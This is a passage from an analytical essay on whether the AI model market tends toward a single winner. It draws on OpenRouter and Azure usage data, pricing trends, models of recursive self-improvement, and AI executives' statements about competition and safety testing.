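New developers often have to pay a premium to hire staff from the leading developers. This makes entry more expensive, but the new staff bring methods that the leaders never published. Developers now publish fewer of their methods. Most shared their research freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then began to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and design, citing both competition and safety.

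In 2023, Meta offered a language model called Llama to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online, and within a month other groups had built several new models from them. By the end of the year, nearly 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants, according to Azoulay and colleagues. The leak gave a capable model to people who could never have afforded to train one, but Azoulay and colleagues still expected a few large firms to dominate because these people lacked Meta's computing power and its billions of users.

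Rivals can also learn from a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the leading model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Researchers at Stanford used answers from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, a small model based on Llama. Results like these led a Google engineer to warn, in a memo that leaked in May 2023, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". Later research found that imitation models did about as well as the larger ones on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth.

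Good imitations would still make it harder to recover the cost of the original. Suppose the $2 billion model from the earlier example sells a billion units in its first six months and a billion in the next six. If a rival can distil an equally good model for $200 million by the middle of the year, the leader may have only six months to recover its costs, so it has to charge $3 a unit instead of $2 to break even. The rival can break even selling the second billion units at $1.20 each.

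But distillation only helps a rival follow the leader, because it requires a finished model to learn from. Rivals cannot distil a model that its developer keeps to itself, so a company that expects them to copy its best model quickly may prefer to use it internally or offer it only to a few trusted customers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, save users even the cost of distillation. In 2024 they were not far behind the best closed models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 16 months after the original GPT-4, and people rated its answers higher than GPT-4's in side-by-side comparisons. Another open-weight model may have passed GPT-4 earlier, so this lag was at most 16 months. By the same measure, the best closed model in September 2024 would have beaten Llama 3.1 in about 57% of comparisons. The gap was probably larger on difficult work, such as writing a long program,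 because the ratings came from whatever questions users happened to ask.

A company that gives models away needs a reason to pay for developing them. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models cost it few sales. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for a competitive market might be a "rogue" technology giant of this kind, but they doubted that Meta would keep its models open if its business interests changed.

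### Whether data protects the leader

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi think data helped the largest technology companies become entrenched and may do the same in AI. They note that half of the companies listed on American stock markets disappear within about ten and a half years, yet Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have dominated several markets for years. Part of their explanation is the loop between users and data that helped Google in search.

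In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar (2025) dispute that data keeps new developers out of the market. They argue that developers can collect public web pages, license private collections or buy from specialist suppliers, and that the owners of data have good reason to sell to everyone. Some of the best evidence for their view is that OpenAI took an early lead over Google and Meta without comparable records of what people search for, watch and post. Abbott and Marar also emphasize the number of new developers, although several of them had partnerships with large companies.

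In their view, the price of data is an ordinary capital cost, and it should count as a barrier to entry only if it keeps firms out in a way that leaves consumers worse off than some intervention would. That may be a sensible rule for a court, but the training-cost argument is about capital costs. If a new developer has to pay $500 million for data that the first one collected for free, its training bill in the earlier example rises from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The supply of free data has also been shrinking. Korinek and Vipra cite a study in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler.

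Developers can partly replace scarce data with synthetic data, which AI models or simulations generate. One estimate in the same paper was that about 70% of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic. But generating it takes a lot of computing power, which favours the companies with the most chips.

User feedback is different, because only the developer with the users gets it. But additional feedback may become less valuable as it accumulates, as search data does. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that if this happens quickly enough, such data can help a lagging firm more than the leader. Korinek and Vipra don't think user feedback is the main source of improvement in models. Azoulay and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about competition, thought it too early to say that feedback would favour the firms best able to collect it. So data probably makes entry more expensive, but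 there is little evidence so far that it would let one developer build a growing lead over the others.

### AI that does AI research

Using AI to do AI research could have a much stronger effect on a technical lead. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster, leaving rivals with worse tools further behind.

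Measure the leader's advantage, L, as the number of months of progress at today's pace that would close the gap. Better tools make the lead grow at a rate a, while copying makes it shrink at a rate b, so

change in L per month = (a − b)L.

If a is 5% a month and b is 15%, the lead shrinks by 10% a month. A four-month lead then falls to two months after about seven months (ln 2 / 0.10 ≈ 6.9) and to one month after about fourteen. If the two rates are swapped, the lead grows to eight months after about seven months and to sixteen after about fourteen.

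Only the leader's extra speed relative to its rivals counts towards a. If every developer has equally good coding assistants, AI speeds them all up equally and adds nothing to a. The rate a is highest when the leader uses a much better model internally than its rivals can buy. Keeping that model private also lowers b, because rivals can't distil it. A widening gap between internal and public models would therefore be a better sign of a lasting lead than fast progress in general.

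A follower can also fall further behind in ability while its delay stays the same. Suppose two developers have the same resources, and the follower reaches every stage four months after the leader. If progress speeds up from 10 to 20 points a month on some test, the gap between them grows from 40 points to 80, though the follower is still four months behind. Customers compare the models available at the time, so the follower may lose business even though its delay has not grown.

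### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps accelerating without growth in staff or computing power for training. The paper's model tracks the efficiency of algorithms, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

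More efficient algorithms change the rate of further improvement directly, usually for the worse, because the easy ideas run out. They also produce more capable models, which can then help with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

d + c × m > 1.

A 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of new improvements by d%. It also makes models m% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises that rate by c%, so the total effect is (d + cm)%. With invented values of d = 0.4, c = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the total is 0.8%. The rate of new improvements then grows more slowly than efficiency, so progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates.

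Cunningham and colleagues then apply the condition to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. Because these gains compound, a ten-point rise in the index would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point, and about four times as productive at 15%.

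These figures are very uncertain. Two of the researchers who produced them call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft in a July note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

AI companies' own figures look more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to a summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and each employee produces eight times as much code.

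Eight times as much useful code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on programming and the other 60 perhaps on deciding which experiments to run and waiting for the results. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the project takes 65 days, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. According to METR, both Anthropic and OpenAI published useful data on AI's contribution to their research in the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces and how fast the companies' algorithms are improving, which would be much more informative than the amount of code.

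Who benefits from the research will also depend on what slows it down. If good judgement is scarce, a rival can hire the people who have it. If computing power for experiments is scarce, the developer with the most chips may gain ground even if its current model is only second best. AI could also become very good at improving AI training without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a bank, in which case a developer might be years ahead in research but have only a slight lead in the market.

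A lead can grow even below the 15% threshold for acceleration. If frontier models improve by one point a month and each point makes research 9% more productive, a in the earlier formula is at most about 9% a month, and lower if part of the progress comes from larger training runs. The lead would still shrink if rivals closed 15% of it each month by copying, but it would grow if secrecy cut that rate to 5%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of b, so the evidence doesn't rule out a lasting lead even if research never accelerates by itself.

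The same two rates determine how far a safety check sets a developer back. Suppose a developer keeps its own researchers from using a new model for two months while it tests whether the model behaves safely, and loses two months of progress. If leads shrink by 10% a month, the loss falls to about one month after seven months. If they grow by 10% a month, it doubles to about four. Testing before a public release causes much less delay, because the developer can keep using the model in its own research. A developer that thinks leads compound therefore has the most reason to skimp on checks before internal use, where outsiders are least likely to notice.

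## What market shares, prices and changes of leader show

A tipped market, serial displacement and competition in the market would each produce a different pattern of market shares and prices among foundation model developers.

| | Tipped market | Serial displacement | Competition in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's share | High and stable, or rising | High until a better product arrives | Moderate |
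| Former leaders | Fade and don't recover | Lose most customers but can return | Keep many of their customers |
| Price compared with cost | High | High until the next leader arrives | Low |

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's data on prices and usage with company records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. These data cover businesses and programmers who build models into their own software, but not people who use ChatGPT on its website or app.

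### Falling prices and firm prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model in GPT-4's class cost about a thousandth as much after two years. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its release in March 2023, so the same ability would now cost about 3 cents. By comparison, telephone deregulation in the 1990s cut the price of a long-distance call by about 90% over 15 years, according to the paper's 2026 version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

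But customers did not pay much less per token. Throughout 2025, the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. As prices fell, customers moved to better models.

Developers of closed models also rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. Weighted by usage, the prices of closed models changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A customer who always buys the newest Sonnet therefore sees a steady price, even though models with the abilities of two years ago have become much cheaper.

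*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found no clear downward trend in the price of flagship models, which might suggest that their developers have market power. However, Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. If a developer sold its best model for $2, the model would drop out of the group, so the method could hardly have found a large fall.

Du also compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at $15 per million tokens, with DeepSeek's R1, at $0.55. He argues that nobody could profitably sell such a model at DeepSeek's price if it were expensive to run, and concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run, but even if either assumption is wrong, OpenAI now had a much cheaper rival.

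Falling prices can't settle the question, because technology has also cut costs. Suppose a developer's cost per sale falls from $10 to $1 and its price from $12 to $6. The price has halved, but profit per sale has risen from $2 to $5. The 2026 version of the Demirer paper names three causes of the price fall: more efficient models, cheaper hardware and serving, and competition. The price figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

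The evidence for competition is strongest among open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can sell access to one, and more than 20 companies sell some of them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with similar test scores. Closed models still had about three-quarters of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. Their customers may have been paying for abilities that the tests miss, or for privacy, support or a familiar name.

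That preference may not have lasted. By June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could classify on OpenRouter. His figure is a snapshot and may include free use, but such a large change suggests many of these customers were willing to leave closed models.

### Changes of model and changes of supplier

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's usage peaked at about half in early 2025. Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Over the year, the largest developer's share ranged from about 25% to 50% and the second's from about 15% to 30%.

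This pattern doesn't fit a tipped market. In the two-product model in the second section, strong network effects make a lead grow, but Anthropic's lead disappeared within months. Serial displacement doesn't fit very well either, because the developers that lost first place kept many of their customers. Google and Anthropic together had more than half of all usage until September 2025, even though they kept overtaking each other.

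Individual models come and go much faster. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage. They had about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released.

But many of these changes happen within one company. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while rival models were hardly affected. Similarly, in October 2026, an update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter within about a week, as use of the earlier version fell by 41%.

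Tunguz (2025) reports from OpenRouter's data that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Some of those users must have moved to a newer model from the same developer, so the developer did not lose them.

Fradkin found that customers adopt a better model quickly and that demand settles within a few weeks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more usage than the models he compared it with, but none of them lost usage at the same time, so it seems to have attracted new work. In a market that grows this way, a developer that launches late may miss some of the growth but keep most of its existing customers.

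### How concentrated the market is

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The HHI is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four companies with equal shares.

Du reports that the HHI for access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period, and DeepSeek reached 13% within 18 months. He describes the market as "self-correcting" and sees antitrust action as less urgent.

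These figures are much less reliable than they look. Du had data on prices, training costs and technical details, but not on sales volumes. He says he estimated market shares from a proxy, but doesn't explain what it was. The first HHI depends almost entirely on his estimate of 65% for OpenAI, which contributes 4,225 points (65 squared), or 93% of the total. If OpenAI's share in 2026 was actually 50%, and the other shares were proportionally smaller, the second HHI would be about 3,000 instead of 2,086.

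Du also calls the market "moderately concentrated" because 2,086 is below 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, which even his own figure exceeds. The direction of the change is plausible, given how many developers caught up with GPT-4, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

OpenRouter does count usage, and its figures for the week of 19 October 2026 give an HHI of about 1,600. DeepSeek had the largest share of requests at 26.5%, while OpenAI had 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. But requests are a poor guide to spending. If Anthropic earned ten times as much per request as every other company, its 5.5% of requests would bring in 37% of the money.

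Concentration is much higher within particular kinds of work. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found an HHI of nearly 8,000 for translation, roughly that of a market split 89% to 11% between two companies. Programming, health and marketing were each between 3,000 and 5,000. Programming looks more like serial displacement than the overall market does, because the top model changed with almost every major release. But until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, each new leader was another Claude model.

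A developer that earns most of its money from programming has much more to lose from a single rival launch than one that sells many kinds of service, because the latter can lose the lead in one and still have customers in the others.

Most new suppliers have entered with open-weight models. The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but the number with closed models stayed at ten from April onwards. Much of the competition therefore depends on companies willing to give their models away.

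### The most capable model and the most used model

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the lead, according to Epoch AI. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Here too, the lead changes between models more often than between companies. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days. On Epoch's published scores, OpenAI also had the top model from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. For much of that time OpenAI was replacing its own models, so the count of 17 leaders overstates how often the lead passed from one company to another.

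Some leads are too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro now leads by 0.3 points, and the margin of error around each score spans more than ten points. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new tests and counts any difference, however small, as a change of leader.

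OpenAI led in capability, but Demirer and colleagues found that only Anthropic, Google and xAI had the most customers on OpenRouter during 2025. DeepSeek led in October 2026, although Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure.

One reason is that much of the work, such as translating a shop's product descriptions, doesn't need the best model. In December 2025 about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, when the best model scored more than 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

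This is mildly reassuring about safety. If a developer spends two months testing a model that would have taken the lead, a competitor may well release a better one first, since the typical lead lasts less than two months. The developer would lose some publicity and the customers who always want the best model. But the many customers who choose on price, speed or familiarity would still have reason to buy.

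### Customers who use one model

The Azure records seem less consistent with easy switching. In any given month, more than half of the companies used a single model. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still sent more than 90% of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mostly trying out alternatives rather than relying on several models at once.

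Multi-homing therefore offers less protection against tipping than the number of available models suggests. But a company that uses one model at a time may change it often. The records also show little about how many developers a company buys from. OpenAI's were the only widely used closed models on Azure in this period, so a company with two models there may have bought both from OpenAI, and a company with one may also have bought Claude through Amazon. The abstract of the 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which is based on OpenRouter data, omits the single-model finding.

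Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter use several models. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code, for example, sent work to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. This is consistent with the Azure finding, because an app has many users, who may each have one favourite.

Even OpenRouter's customers don't always buy the cheapest model. In spring 2025 they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that customers liked the brand or the way it worked with their tools.

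Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a company selling access to an open-weight model cuts its price by 1%, its usage rises by only about 1.1%. If customers cared only about price, a small cut would attract nearly everyone who uses that model through other sellers. Differences in speed and reliability probably explain part of the weak response, and some sellers may lack the chips to serve more customers.

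### How far the evidence reaches

OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so it attracts customers who want to switch. It is also small. Its customers spent just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, a rate of about $73 million a year. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that businesses were spending $8.4 billion on this kind of access by the middle of that year. If that figure is a yearly rate, OpenRouter handled about 1% of the spending. If a developer's share of OpenRouter fell from 50% to 5% and nobody else switched, its share of the whole market would drop by less than half a percentage point.

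Azure's customers are probably more typical of large companies, but it sold too few rival closed models at the time for its records to show how customers switch between developers. Neither source shows how often a bank or an insurer that has built its systems around one developer moves to another, and these customers have the highest switching costs.

Low prices are also hard to interpret because developers may sell below cost either because competition forces them to or in the hope of dominating the market later. Two of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in late October 2026 were free versions, from MiniMax and Nvidia. The companies earn no direct revenue from these versions, so they must expect some other benefit, such as attention, feedback or demand for chips.

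Market shares give little warning before a market tips. In the two-product model with strong network effects, a product that starts with 51% of the market still has less than 58% halfway through the time it takes to capture the whole market. The HHI has by then risen only from 5,002 to about 5,115, so an economist would still see two healthy rivals.

Still, the changes of leader on OpenRouter are more informative than market shares at a single date. In that model a lead never reverses by itself, whereas Anthropic, Google and xAI overtook one another within a year. This is good evidence that there is no strong network effect among customers who can switch easily, and that competition in the market describes them better than either alternative. Extending that conclusion to the whole business market would require evidence of similar reversals among large corporate customers.

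Consumers may behave differently. A business can run two models on the same thousand invoices and compare the results, while most people judge an assistant by habit and a few conversations. Many consumers also pay nothing, so a rival can't attract them with a lower price. A developer's total revenue doesn't show this difference because it combines subscriptions with sales to businesses. The annualised figures that AI companies announce are also often one month's unaudited revenue multiplied by twelve. Only one in five AI users had more than one app, according to the February 2026 report mentioned earlier. If most of the rest use the same app, the consumer market could be close to tipping even while businesses move freely between suppliers.

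## What AI company leaders say about winner-take-all markets

Developers don't know how the market will turn out when they decide how much to spend and how long to test, so their leaders act on what they expect. Evidence that business customers still switch suppliers won't do much to reassure a chief executive who thinks the next two years will settle the outcome.

When AI company leaders talk about winning, they may mean getting most of the customers, building a technical lead that nobody can close, or gaining power over other countries and everyone who uses the technology. A leader could expect many companies to keep selling models and still expect one to build such a technical lead. If one developer's models began to improve themselves much faster than anyone else's, its rivals might keep their customers for another year but lose any chance of catching up.

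### Control of advanced AI

The strongest statements about a single winner are also the oldest, and they have little to do with customers. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A month later Altman sent Musk a five-part plan whose mission was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. The Verge (2026) lists the plan among the exhibits from the jury trial.

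Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Musk was afraid of what its head, Demis Hassabis, might do. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The best-known phrase from this period, that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", isn't Musk's own. It comes from a description of his worries by two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does better than people at most things.)

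By September 2017 the co-founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI, and Sutskever and Brockman had begun to worry about Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces their 20 September email to him, which said the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their reply that the negotiation had shown it was extremely important to him. Musk answered that they could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit.

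The emails are better evidence of what the founders believed than most public statements, because they weren't writing for investors or regulators. They were negotiating, though, and the danger of one man controlling AGI was a useful argument against giving him most of the shares. The selection may also be skewed, because OpenAI published many of the emails itself to discredit Musk's lawsuit, in a post where it told him "You can't sue your way to AGI". Even so, the founders clearly took the idea of a single winner seriously. They disagreed about whether to fear Google, Hassabis or Musk, and none of the passages above is about market share.

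Those descriptions of Hassabis are poor evidence of his views, because his rivals wrote them. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind American ones, so he evidently didn't think it was too late to catch the leaders. But he doubted that Chinese companies had shown they could make a major breakthrough of their own.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the clearest argument about countries winning. In a January 2025 essay, he supported American limits on the sale of AI chips to China. He argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with the most powerful systems for a while. Since AI can help to build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The winner would be a group of countries, which could still contain several competing companies. Amodei was trying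 to influence policy, and the limits would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. A sincere believer and a company that just wanted weaker rivals would lobby for the same rules, so there is little evidence of what leaders believe about this kind of winning beyond what they say.

### A lead too large to close

In 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The news site TechCrunch obtained the pitch, and AIwire (2023) repeated the main passage.

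Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural, though people often cite this sentence as a prediction of a single winner. It may have meant that a few developers would get far ahead of everyone who had missed those rounds of training. In that case, Anthropic could keep level with OpenAI and still expect newcomers to fail. It may also have meant that OpenAI would be left behind, which is a more natural suggestion to make to someone who might invest $300 million. Either way, Anthropic was pitching a technical lead and assuming that it would last.

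The prediction can't be checked yet, because it concerns the models that come after those of 2026, but the early signs are against it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they wouldn't show whether a developer had pulled far ahead with a model it kept private.

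Anthropic described its prospects very differently in late October 2026, when it published its S-1, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". That sounds like a reversal of the 2023 pitch, but the same document apparently contains a version of the older belief. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would build its next AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. (This is thezvi's summary and not Anthropic's wording.)

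The two statements are compatible. Models on sale may become harder to tell apart while the ability to automate research decides which developers can afford to stay at the frontier. Anthropic may now expect a decisive lead to come from the research process rather than from one generation of models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged that AI-built models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

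Both documents were written for investors, but they carried different legal risks, which probably explains some of the difference in tone. A start-up making a private pitch wants to sound as if it can't lose, while a company going public can be sued over risks it left out, so its lawyers list as many as they can. CBS quotes Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, saying such long lists are common. A warning that products "may" become more alike is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders changed their minds. The claim that the company must automate its research or lose is more specific, but it also gives investors a reason to invest heavily.

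### Customers

Several leaders predict that a number of sellers will survive in the market for products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that he expected a few closed models and an open-source alternative that would stop any of them from taking the whole market. He argued that corporate buyers insist on having more than one supplier, but said some consumer markets might still go to one company. This roughly matches the usage data, in which the case for tipping is stronger among consumers than among businesses. But Microsoft sells many developers' models through Azure, so it benefits if no developer dominates. It also lost a major monopoly case, which gives Nadella good reason not to predict another monopoly in public.

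Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar argument in a public letter in July 2024. He expected AI development to stay very competitive, so giving away any particular model would not lose Meta a large advantage. He also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He wanted programmers to build on Llama, and an advertising company benefits when the models it uses are cheap and plentiful.

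Altman's later view is harder to classify. In March 2025 Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked him whether a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be more valuable in five years. Altman chose the website, although in 2015 he had cared about who would build advanced AI first. He didn't predict that other sellers would disappear. His answer favored OpenAI's strengths, since ChatGPT had about 800 million monthly users at the end of 2025, against about 20 million for Anthropic's Claude, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

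Musk's companies now describe themselves as behind in AI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. In its *S-1/A*, an amended registration document, it warned that some competitors, "particularly in our AI segment", had more money and better technical resources, and might also cut prices, bundle services or get better deals with suppliers and distributors. Much of this is standard wording, but SpaceX was more confident about its other businesses. It said that it had outperformed certain competitors in rockets and satellite internet, and that its leading position in launches could attract antitrust scrutiny. Its willingness to claim a strong position where it had one makes its modesty about AI somewhat more believable.

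Antitrust defendants have the most obvious reason to say they face fierce competition. Google's claim on appeal that it faces intense competition in search may be true, but it would have said much the same if it expected to remain dominant.

A market leader's request for everyone to slow down raises the opposite suspicion, that the company wants to protect its lead. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing frontier development, Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* asked what market leader wouldn't want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but it found Anthropic's leaders sincere. Leaders can believe a statement that also serves their company's interests, so motive alone is not a reason to dismiss any of these claims.

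### How a mistaken belief can drive a race

Suppose a developer can launch a model now or spend two more months testing it while a rival launches. The market will in fact stay divided, so the delay would cost only £100 million in lost sales. Skipping the test would cost £300 million on average, in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. A developer that knew this would run the test.

Now suppose its chief executive thinks there is a chance p that whoever launches first will take the whole market, in which case waiting would cost £2 billion. The expected cost of waiting is

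(1 − p) × £100 million + p × £2 billion.

This is more than £300 million if p is above about 10.5%. A chief executive who sees a one-in-nine chance of a winner-take-all market will therefore skip the test, even though he considers such a market unlikely and it was in fact never going to happen.

If a company leader skips tests because he believes the market is winner-take-all, rivals who don't share his belief may skip theirs too. For example, a sceptical rival might test its model, launch two months after him and accept a £100 million loss from the delay. If he skips the next test as well, the gap may grow to four months. Customers who would wait two months for their usual supplier may not wait four, so the rival's loss could rise to £350 million, which would lead it to skip its test too.

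A leader who doubts that AI is a winner-take-all market also has to raise money and hire staff from people who may believe it is. When Altman and Brockman planned to start OpenAI with $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to OpenAI's account, reported by Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit, about a seventh of the announced figure.

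Musk later told his co-founders that OpenAI would fail. We can't tell whether it would have failed as it then stood, because it created a profit-making arm in March 2019 and then raised far more money. Fear of losing to Google had helped make the case for getting much bigger.

The same fear can make a single winner less likely. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly so that Google wouldn't be first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Their reasons differed, but each attempt to keep somebody else from controlling the technology added another competitor. Belief in a single winner can also help produce one if customers choose the company they expect to dominate, as described in the section on tipping. The effect depends largely on whether the people who believe this are mainly customers, who gather around one supplier, or founders and investors, who pay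 for new ones.

### What companies do

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spending far more than their current sales justify, as we would expect if their leaders believe that one company will win. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had cloud commitments of about $1.4 trillion and forecast operating losses of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue that year. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, which TechCentral.ie equates to nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026.

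Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, its spending commitments equal about six years of revenue, and its cloud contracts run for seven to ten years. Anthropic would still need to grow because it has other costs, but it could meet these commitments as one of several large sellers. Heavy spending is therefore about as consistent with a belief in rapidly growing demand as with a belief in a single winner.

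Leaders who deny that one company will win have also spent heavily. Microsoft planned to put about $80 billion into AI data centres in the same financial year that Nadella predicted there would be several suppliers. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that giving away a model would do Meta little harm. In September 2025 he said in a podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow to reach superintelligence. He may have expected companies to compete on products while fearing that someone would gain a decisive technical lead. He may also have thought that Meta would need huge budgets just to remain one of several competitors, as in the industries that Sutton studied.

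Anthropic's large cash balance is weak evidence about whether its leaders believed their own pitch that the models of 2025 and 2026 would settle the contest. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Leaders who believed the pitch would presumably have spent the money on those models, but most of it came too late to make much difference to them. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic had only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025.

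Release timing is just as ambiguous. After Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. The company paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, and moved people to speeding up and improving ChatGPT. It gave up near-term revenue to protect its audience, as we would expect if Altman thinks a billion users are worth more than the best model. But a company in an ordinary competitive market might do much the same if it were losing customers to a better rival. And because the paused projects were commercial, the episode shows that OpenAI was in a hurry but not that it traded safety for speed.

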